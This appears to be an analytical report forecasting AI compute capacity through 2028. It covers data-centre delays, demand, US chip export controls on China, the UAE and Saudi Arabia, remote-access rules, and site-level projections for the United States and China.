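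The best-known figures on delays come from Sightline Climate, a data firm. Of 110 projects due to open in 2025, 26 per cent were late, and developers quietly changed the target dates of another 10 per cent, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). Sightline expected 30 to 50 per cent of projects due in 2026 to be delayed. Latitude Media reports that developers planned to open at least 16 gigawatts of capacity that year but had only 5 under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that as much as 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

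SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline's count is several times too low. Using satellite images, it found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States.

Chip sales support SemiAnalysis on this point. Sightline's 16 gigawatts for 2026 was nearly triple what developers had built the year before, so it must have counted about 6 gigawatts for 2025. But the 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would need at least 13 gigawatts, even if all were GB200s. Some of those chips were still waiting for installation, and others went into smaller or existing buildings, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Sightline's estimate of the share of projects that run late could still be about right if the sites it misses run late as often as those it finds.

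SynMax, another satellite analysis firm, found that about 40 per cent of American sites due in 2026 might be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied this. SynMax also projects that developers will miss their 22.6-gigawatt target for the year by at least 4 gigawatts, or about 18 per cent.

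Delays of this size would have a modest effect on the world total. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and 40 per cent of new compute starts running three months late, the total running at the end of 2028 would be about 8 per cent lower. The effect might be smaller, because chips are scarce and suppliers can send them to another site that is ready. A country with only one or two large projects could lose a much larger share of its compute, since the replacement site may be abroad.

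### Discounting an announced site

An analyst should first check who is paying for a proposed data centre. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips, so a 5-gigawatt campus would cost about $150 billion. About 80 per cent of the power in the 2025 proposals is at colocation sites, where the developer rents space to other companies and usually needs tenants to secure loans. A signed lease with a hyperscaler is therefore much better evidence that a site will be built than a developer's plan.

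In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. In August, however, it concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit for the leading developers.

Forecasters next check whether a planned site will have power. A site with neither a connection date from the grid operator nor its own power plant may be built but unable to run. Two-thirds of the 2025 proposals depend on the public grid alone, according to Uptime Institute. A quarter of the projects that Sightline expected in 2026 hadn't disclosed a source of power.

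The developer also needs chips and, outside the United States, may need an export licence to buy them. If an order names the chip model and delivery date, an analyst can count the H100e ordered instead of assuming a number per gigawatt.

Large sites also open in phases. Suppose a developer announces a one-gigawatt site "by 2028", built in four 250-megawatt phases. The phases finish at the end of 2027, in mid-2028, at the end of 2028 and in mid-2029, and each takes three months to fill with chips.

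| Step | H100e at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| Whole site, filled with Rubins | 1,700,000 |
| Only the two phases with running chips | 850,000 |
| First phase filled with GB300s instead | 625,000 |
| Multiplied by a 50 per cent chance of construction | about 310,000 |

The final figure is less than a fifth of the first. It is an average for adding up many projects, and this one will probably end up with either far more or nothing. The 50 per cent should also vary by site, because one with a roof, a substation and a chip order deserves a much smaller discount than one that has only been announced.

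Lists of sites are also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Because the database includes only sites where construction has started, it extends no more than two or three years ahead. A site that opens in late 2028 may not appear in any list until 2027. Adding up announcements can therefore give a total that is too low, even though many of the projects will fail.

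### Estimating demand

A demand forecaster estimates how much customers will spend on AI or how much they will use it, then converts that into a number of chips. S&P Global (2026) projects that revenue from infrastructure for running AI models will rise from $101 billion in 2025 to $532 billion in 2030, and that revenue from training infrastructure will rise from $127 billion to $336 billion. Combined revenue would grow 31 per cent a year. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more compute each year, annual additions of compute grow 1.7-fold a year, and the world total reaches only about 145 million H100e at the end of 2028.

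Other forecasts start from electricity. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that the electricity use of six large technology companies will rise from 118 terawatt-hours in 2024 to between 239 and 295 in 2030. The range comes largely from the assumption that the companies expand their sites by 15, 25 or 35 per cent, so it gives little independent evidence about how fast demand will grow.

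Demand for AI has also grown faster than forecasters could reasonably have expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI forecast internally that its data centre capacity would grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its compute would grow faster.

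The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more compute than suppliers could provide. As long as that remains true, factories and power connections will limit the total, so a higher forecast of demand should not raise the forecast of compute. Demand would become the limit if AI companies' revenue stopped growing fast enough to pay for the construction.

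### How well did an old forecast do?

AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecast that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027. The table compares its forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and the sales projection for later years.

| End of year | AI 2027 forecast (million H100e) | Estimate or projection now (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 46–53 |
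| 2027 | 100 | 98–134 |

The AI 2027 forecast has been fairly accurate so far, though slightly too low. At recent growth rates, sales probably passed 40 million H100e around the end of September 2026, three months earlier than forecast. To reach the 100 million forecast for the end of 2027, annual additions need to little more than double in both 2026 and 2027. AI 2027 measures compute by total processing performance (TPP), which counts each B300 as more H100e, so the real totals would be even higher on that measure.

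Some of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. AI 2027 put the stock at the end of 2024 at 8.5 million H100e, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 6.7 million. It then forecast that the stock would roughly double in 2025, but the stock tripled.

A crowd forecast from later in 2025 has done worse. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) showed an estimate of 64.8 million H100e, though from only three forecasters. That estimate would be right only if chipmakers sold less compute in 2027 than in 2026.

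AI 2027 was much less accurate about electricity. It forecast that the world's AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, half of the 30 that Epoch AI estimates for all the chips sold by then. It assumed 750 watts per H100e, but the real figure was about 1,500. Converting a correct forecast of 30 gigawatts at 750 watts per H100e would have given 40 million H100e, twice the actual total.

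## What do US export controls let each country buy?

Companies in the UK and France can buy American AI chips without a licence, in any quantity. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia need a US licence, and each licence limits how many chips they get. China can apply for chips worth up to about 1.3 H100e each, which includes the H200 but not Nvidia's newer flagships. Beijing has also limited imports of the chips China can apply for. Since 19 November 2026, US rules have also restricted how much compute Chinese companies can rent abroad.

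### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. The foreign direct product rule extends BIS's authority to advanced chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, wherever those chips are shipped. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with American equipment, so shipping them from Taiwan to Malaysia can require a US licence.

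BIS also controls what happens to chips after the first sale, including re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers to a new user or use within a country. A company in Singapore that passes on restricted chips can therefore break US law even if it had no part in the original purchase. BIS can then add the company to its Entity List, which restricts its access to American goods and technology.

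BIS has applied similar reasoning to Chinese chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That makes Huawei a risky alternative for a Gulf company that also wants to buy from Nvidia.

### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security said the first controls, in October 2022, were meant to limit China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 to China without a licence because their links were slower than 600 gigabytes per second.

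In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and required a licence to export any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more (0.30 of an H100) to China. The requirement also covered some chips with a TPP of at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 if their performance was high enough for their area. The H20, at 2,368, falls just under the 2,400 limit. None of these limits covered memory, so Nvidia didn't have to reduce the H20's memory to comply. The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement to several dozen other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, partly to stop chips reaching China through them.

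In December 2024, BIS introduced new controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment and widened US authority over goods made abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). South Korean companies make most of this memory, so the controls would have achieved little without that wider authority. Unlike the earlier limits on finished chips, the new controls restrict how many AI chips China can make.

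The "diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have been the broadest control, requiring a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. It exempted the UK, France and 16 other close partners. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, would each have had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100e, with more available to approved companies. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS removed it in November 2026, so forecasts that still apply its national caps are out of date.

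### What China can buy

The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence for them, then said in July that it would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. President Trump announced in December that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, for a 25 per cent payment.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, sets out the terms. BIS decides case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X is just under the TPP limit, at about 20,900. Faster chips face a presumption of denial, meaning that BIS will normally refuse them, including the B200,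 which has a TPP of up to 40,000.

The rule also limits eligibility to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Without that condition, Nvidia could have designed another chip for China to fit the thresholds. Half a B200, for example, would fit, with a TPP of about 20,000 and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second.

An exporter must certify that its sales won't delay American customers' orders or divert factory capacity from making their chips. It must show that the Chinese buyer will keep military users out, and list any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely. Samples from every shipment must be tested in the United States by an independent American laboratory.

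That testing requirement helps the government collect its payment. The licensing rule doesn't mention a payment, but in January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of chips such as the H200, with exemptions for those kept for use in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country for testing before they can go to China, so they incur the tariff.

The volume limit caps a company's total exports of each chip to China at half the number it has shipped to customers in the United States between the chip's launch and the date of the licence application. Nvidia doesn't publish H200 shipments by country. As an example, if half of the 4 million Hopper chips it had shipped outside China by October 2025 were H200s, and 72 per cent of those went to the United States, Nvidia could sell China about 720,000 H200s. These would provide roughly 70 per cent as much compute as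 Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

This ceiling will probably rise slowly, because American customers now mostly buy newer chips. If BIS keeps the same thresholds until 2028, H200 sales will matter less and less to China's position relative to the United States.

Chinese companies can't avoid the limits by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS still presumes it will deny license applications for Chinese-owned companies outside China, even for an H200 that the parent company could have applied to import. Lawyers saw BIS's June 2026 guidance on such subsidiaries as a clarification of existing rules (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*).

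### Beijing's own limits

A US licence doesn't guarantee a sale. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if construction was at an early stage.

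Beijing was also cautious about the H200. According to Reuters, Chinese customs officers were told in January 2026 not to let it in, but later that month the government approved purchases by a few large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Beijing appears to be letting companies that urgently need compute buy some foreign chips while leaving the rest of the market to Huawei and its Chinese rivals. The US ceiling is therefore only an upper bound on sales.

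### The Gulf states, the UK and France

The US requires a licence to export advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The November rule restores that requirement as it stood before the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The US has published no national ceiling, so individual licences set the limits.

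In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati technology company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. That is about 88,000 H100e by 8-bit speed, or 133,000 by TPP, which is more than double the basic allocation the diffusion rule would have given either company's whole country. The same month, Microsoft disclosed licences to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100e, to the UAE.

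In May 2025 Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, more than 14 times G42's authorisation. Companies still need a licence to ship the chips. Later licences may have narrowed the gap between the number agreed and the number licensed.

With the diffusion rule removed, the UK and France face no licence requirement based on location. The table covers buyers without Chinese ownership, except in the row for China.

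| Location of buyer | Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin | Nvidia H200 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Licence, normally refused | Licence, case by case | Half of US shipments of the same chip |
| UAE | Licence | Licence | Set by each licence |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence | Set by each licence |
| UK | No licence | No licence | None |
| France | No licence | No licence | None |

Whether a purchase needs a US licence can depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips will go. A Chinese company buying for a data centre in France needs a licence, which BIS will normally refuse. An Emirati company buying for the same data centre doesn't need one, because the headquarters test covers only Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Gulf investors can fund large sites in Europe without the licences they would need at home, though the chips will count as compute hosted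 in Europe.

### Renting compute abroad

Until last month, Chinese companies could usually rent the GB300s they couldn't buy. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls therefore didn't stop data centres from serving customers in countries that couldn't import the chips.

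The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this opening. The rule controls the chips and does not treat remote access itself as an export, although some coverage describes it that way. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

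"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equal to about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. The limit covers a single data centre or several that work together over a network, so a provider can't avoid it by linking small sites.

This limit is tight for training, since 760 H100s at full rated speed would need more than ten years to do the operations used to train xAI's Grok 4. It is looser for running models, because separate sites can serve different users. At the rate in AgentPerf's first results, 200 GB300s could run about 11,500 coding agents. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move training to China and keep running models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

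Data centres that already served Chinese companies must get a licence or stop serving them by 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators that plan to expand and need new chips. AIAIAI.FYI, again citing SemiAnalysis, puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion.

The same rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This exemption covers only those five countries, so an American cloud company can send GB300s to Malaysia without a licence but needs one for the UAE. It would still need a licence to rent large amounts of its compute in Malaysia to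 a Chinese developer.

Chinese companies still have some legal ways to use restricted chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. The GPUs that run these systems can often run language models too, so BIS will depend on operators to know what their tenants are doing. Chinese companies can also use chips in US data centres, because chips that never leave the country aren't exports. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that the Commerce Department has allowed them to use Nvidia hardware there under both Biden and Trump.

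Congress could close that second gap. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would add remote access to the export control law. BIS could then restrict a Chinese company's use of chips in Virginia as well as in Malaysia. A statute would also be harder for a later administration to undo than a BIS rule. The current rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

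Other bills deal with hardware. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to China. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Can the government enforce the rules?

The controls are hard to enforce because BIS has to rely heavily on what exporters and data centre operators know about their customers. A smuggler can buy through a company that looks legitimate and move the servers after delivery, leaving the manufacturer with paperwork that shows a lawful sale.

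Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had complied with the rules. Senators asked him about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

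Huang's two statements are compatible. A company can follow the rules and still lose track of its chips, because the rules mostly concern what it knew at the time of sale. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act would help by showing whether a chip was still where its buyer said it would be. They would help less with rental, because the chip stays in place and only the user changes.

### Do sales slow China's chip industry or add to its compute?

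Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China, including Huang, argue that Chinese developers who can get the chips will keep writing software for them. Huawei would then have fewer customers, less money for research and weaker software. On this view, export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market and speed up the development of a competitor that could later sell chips worldwide.

Opponents of H200 sales to China argue that Chinese chipmakers are limited by manufacturing capacity and memory rather than demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, each imported H200 adds one H100e to China's total instead of replacing a Huawei chip, and developers can use it immediately. Sales could also reduce US compute while memory is scarce, because the high-bandwidth memory in two H200s (282 gigabytes) is almost enough for one B300 (288 gigabytes), which has more computing power than two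 H100s. Exporters must certify that sales to China won't delay American orders, but that is hard to verify when customers want more chips than suppliers can make.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei and Cambricon together sold about 560,000 H100e in 2025. Selling China 720,000 H200s in one year would add more compute than that, so it would increase China's total that year even if the two companies cut production by the full amount they sold in 2025.

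Over several years, slightly slower growth in domestic production could cancel the gain. Suppose Chinese chipmakers would otherwise double their output every year from 2025 to 2028. If the H200 sales reduced that growth to 1.92-fold a year, they would produce about 720,000 H100e less by the end of 2028, as much as China had imported. The dispute is therefore about whether imports would slow Chinese production at all.

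Beijing's behaviour partly supports each side. It discouraged purchases of the H20, which suggests it thought imports could hurt domestic chipmakers, as supporters of sales say. But those restrictions keep customers for domestic chipmakers whatever Washington allows. Chinese companies' willingness to rent compute abroad and buy smuggled chips also suggests that domestic suppliers can't meet their needs. Sales therefore seem more likely to increase China's compute through 2028 than to reduce it, particularly if Beijing admits only chips that its own industry can't replace.

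## How much compute will the United States have by 2028?

The United States will probably host between 100 and 200 million H100e of running AI compute at the end of 2028, up from about 30 million now. The best guess is about 130 million. This figure depends more on how fast worldwide chip sales grow than on the US share of them. Reaching the upper end would require developers to obtain power much faster than they do today.

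### The stock today

If sales kept growing at recent rates, chipmakers had sold 40 to 42 million H100e worldwide by the end of September 2026. According to customs data, 72 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022 is in the United States, or about 30 million H100e. Chips take roughly three months to start running after they are sold, so the country will have about 30 million H100e running at the end of December. This figure excludes American companies' data centres abroad.

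Records of individual sites seem to confirm this, though they aren't an independent check. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. A copy of the records that Globaia (2026) published that month lists 13.9 million H100e running at 86 sites, which implies about 32 million worldwide and 23 million in the United States. *Largest AI Data Center*, a June analysis of the same database, calculates coverage by dividing the compute in the database by Epoch AI's own estimate of sales three months earlier, so an error in the sales estimate would also make the world total from the site records wrong.

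### Projecting from world sales

The simplest projection assumes the United States gets a fixed share of the world's new compute. The US had about 13.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. By the end of 2028, the world will have added 149 million H100e of running chips if annual additions double each year, or 248 million if they grow 2.5-fold each year. The table shows the resulting US total for three shares. The highest, 78 per cent, is the US share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

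| US share of new compute | Additions double each year (million H100e) | Additions grow 2.5-fold each year (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 110 | 175 |
| 72% | 120 | 190 |
| 78% | 130 | 205 |

Using the highest share instead of the lowest adds 20 to 30 million H100e, while using the faster growth rate instead of the slower one adds 65 to 75 million. Counting chips delivered but not yet running would raise the range to about 130 to 260 million.

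### Projecting from construction sites

The sites in Globaia's copy would have 64 million H100e by the end of 2028. If they still made up 44 per cent of the world's compute, the world would have 145 million H100e, and the United States, with 72 per cent of that, would have about 105 million. Because Epoch AI is uncertain about its coverage, the US figure could be anywhere from 60 to 150 million.

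This method probably underestimates the total. A typical American site takes about two years to go from approval to first operation, so many sites that will open in late 2028 weren't yet under construction or on the list in September.

The estimate of 64 million H100e could also be too high. Epoch AI estimates that four large sites in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Texas will be completed on 31 December 2028. Together they account for 13.1 million H100e, a fifth of the total, and a short delay would push some of that into 2029. The September records also count six buildings at Goodnight in Texas. If Crusoe builds only three or four, the total is 1 to 1.5 million H100e too high.

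The records are less useful for the years in between. Globaia's *The Build-out* uses a copy of the records made in early September. For later dates, it assumes that each site grows at a constant rate to its next projected figure. It therefore shows the New Mexico site with about 530,000 H100e this month, although the site had no completed roofs in June.

Power gives another check on the range. Going from 30 million to 130 million H100e would take about 60 gigawatts of facility power, or 30 gigawatts a year, even if every new chip were a Rubin. SynMax projects that developers will open at most 18.6 gigawatts in 2026. Reaching 100 million would take about 20 gigawatts a year, close to the current pace, while reaching 200 million would take 50 gigawatts a year.

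### The largest sites

The table gives the current and planned sizes of six large sites. Power here means IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. The planned figures come from Globaia's copy and from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Owner | Running now | Planned | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW, 1.48 million H100e | 1,531 MW, 1.82 million H100e | February 2027 |
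| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW, 0.82 million H100e | 1,925 MW, 1.75 million H100e | March 2028 |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 369 MW, 0.45 million H100e | 2,263 MW, 4.53 million H100e | May 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (first phase) | Meta | None | 1,632 MW, about 4.2 million H100e | January 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle | None | 1,400 MW, 4.56 million H100e | November 2028 |
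| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | None | 1,750 MW, 5.10 million H100e | December 2028 |

Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the former xAI, which also lets Anthropic use it. According to SpaceX's IPO filing, the first cluster had about 110,000 GB200s, the second had 110,000 GB300s, and the next phase added at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI checked these numbers against the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible in satellite images, and dates the three stages to October 2025, April 2026 and June 2026.

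New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 18 buildings running. It has 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts of power, while Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100e and 824 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta each have about 770,000 H100e. Amazon plans 14 more buildings at New Carlisle. Epoch AI estimated their completion date by adding 22 months to May 2026, because the first 16 buildings took that long from a similar stage.

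The planned sites have far more compute per megawatt than the existing ones because Epoch AI assumes they'll use newer chips. If Oracle's New Mexico site had the same compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 has now, it would hold about 2.1 million H100e instead of 5.1 million. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Rankings also depend on what counts as one site. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than 10 kilometres apart as one site. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, SemiAnalysis groups whole clusters of campuses, which puts Google's sites around Omaha and Columbus at the top.

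### Power and permits

A new data centre usually waits one to three years for a US grid connection, but up to seven in Northern Virginia, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, up from one before the pandemic. In 2024, new power plants above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 months to start operating.

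Developers get around the queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. The original Colossus uses roughly 460 megawatts of them, and Meta plans 400 megawatts of on-site power in Ohio. But large turbines now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. A developer that orders one today may not have it running by the end of 2028. Smaller turbines are easier to get, but supplies are tightening and it is hard to run a gigawatt site on them. Before 2028, power is the most likely limit on sites that haven't yet secured equipment.

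Sites that placed orders earlier are in a better position. Epoch AI expected the new power stations at Hyperion to be ready by this month, more than a year before the first phase opens.

Permits and local opposition have less effect on the national total, because developers can choose another state. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, more than any other state. But moving takes time, and on-site gas power can create new objections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to a gas plant for a Google data centre in Texas that could emit more carbon dioxide each year than San Francisco.

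### Memory and money

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* says high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited AI chip production in 2025. A continued shortage could hold down the US total before 2028, but it would also affect other countries, so the US share would not necessarily fall. Large buyers can sign longer contracts or design their own chips, although custom chips also need high-bandwidth memory. Supply is still growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

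The 60 gigawatts needed to reach 130 million H100e would cost about $1.8 trillion at Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, or $3 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Jensen Huang has given as a possible cost. Spread over two years, that is $0.9 trillion to $1.5 trillion a year. By comparison, America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

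Anthropic's expansion shows how developers raise money beyond their own means. The company announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google backs part of the rent.

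The guarantees make borrowing cheaper. Investors charged 5.75 per cent on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee. The guaranteed lenders also get repaid first, which explains part of the gap.

Epoch AI doesn't expect finance to limit the leading developers soon, but The Information called capital the "primary bottleneck" when introducing a panel of executives from the smaller cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Both views could be right, because smaller companies may not have a company like Google or Broadcom to back their loans. The guarantees also concentrate risk, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic and its guarantors at the same time. If AI revenue stopped growing quickly, finance could become the limit before 2028.

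### Is the US lead fragile?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think so. They modelled the value of a 100-megawatt data centre filled with GB200s in ten countries, counting construction, equipment, electricity, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the site's remaining value. They assumed each chip earns $10 an hour and is in use 70 per cent of the time. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion in the model, and the table shows how much various setbacks would reduce that value.

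| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 per cent of it | $172 million |

The site brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, or over $2 billion a year. A year's delay costs less than that because, in the model, the revenue arrives later instead of being lost. Electricity matters relatively little because the chips and other computing equipment cost so much more.

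Construction times differ more between countries than equipment costs do. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians for places with favourable rules, such as Texas, and exclude early planning and permitting. The UAE ranks first in their model, with a value 3.5 per cent higher than the American site's, but a prolonged war with Iran would drop it to sixth.

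A one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. But it would reduce the site's value by only about 5.5 per cent, while 5 per cent more revenue would raise it by about 8.5 per cent. A company that expects strong demand could still find a delayed American site worth building.

Other countries also have little capacity to make up for a slowdown in American construction soon. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle. A US slowdown before 2028 would therefore probably reduce the world total more than the US share.

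So far that share has been rising. It was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 72 per cent for the whole period since 2022. The share owned by the five largest American hyperscalers has also grown, though some of their chips are abroad.

The US lead could be fragile even though its share of compute is rising. Sites take two years to build, so the chips arriving now mostly go to sites that developers chose in 2024 or earlier, whereas the Carnegie model is about where they will build next. Most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028 are already under construction, so a loss of competitiveness today would mainly affect the US share from 2029 onward.

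## How much compute will China have by 2028?

China will probably have between 5 and 12 million H100e in the country at the end of 2028, up from about 3.5 million now. The best guess is about 8 million delivered, of which about 7 million would be running. China's total would then roughly double in two years, while the US total would more than quadruple. Chinese companies also rent about a million H100e abroad, but November's US rule may force them to give up much of it.

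High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit. Huawei, which makes most of China's AI chips, has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese factories are only starting to produce their own.

### What China had at the end of 2025

In early 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China had obtained from each source, for a total of about 2.8 million H100e, including compute rented abroad.

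| Source | H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese companies' own chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2,845,000 | 1,800,000–4,800,000 |

Nearly half of the legally imported compute came from 1.5 million H20s. Another 62,000 H100e came from about 198,000 A100s that Chinese customers bought before the first export controls, and 22,000 H100e came from AMD's chips.

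Huawei accounts for 701,000 H100e of the Chinese companies' own chips. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, is next with 70,500, followed by Cambricon with 44,000. Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin have about 26,000 each, and five smaller companies have 37,000 between them.

Many of these chips contain foreign-made parts. Huawei bought roughly $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and a teardown of its Ascend 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. ChinaTalk counts such chips as domestic, so the 904,000 figure is a poor guide to what China could make without foreign parts.

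ChinaTalk's total for legal imports and Chinese companies' chips is 1.37 million H100e. Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million, and most of the difference comes from T-Head and other companies that Epoch AI doesn't track. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips to ChinaTalk's total gives about 2 million H100e in China at the end of 2025.

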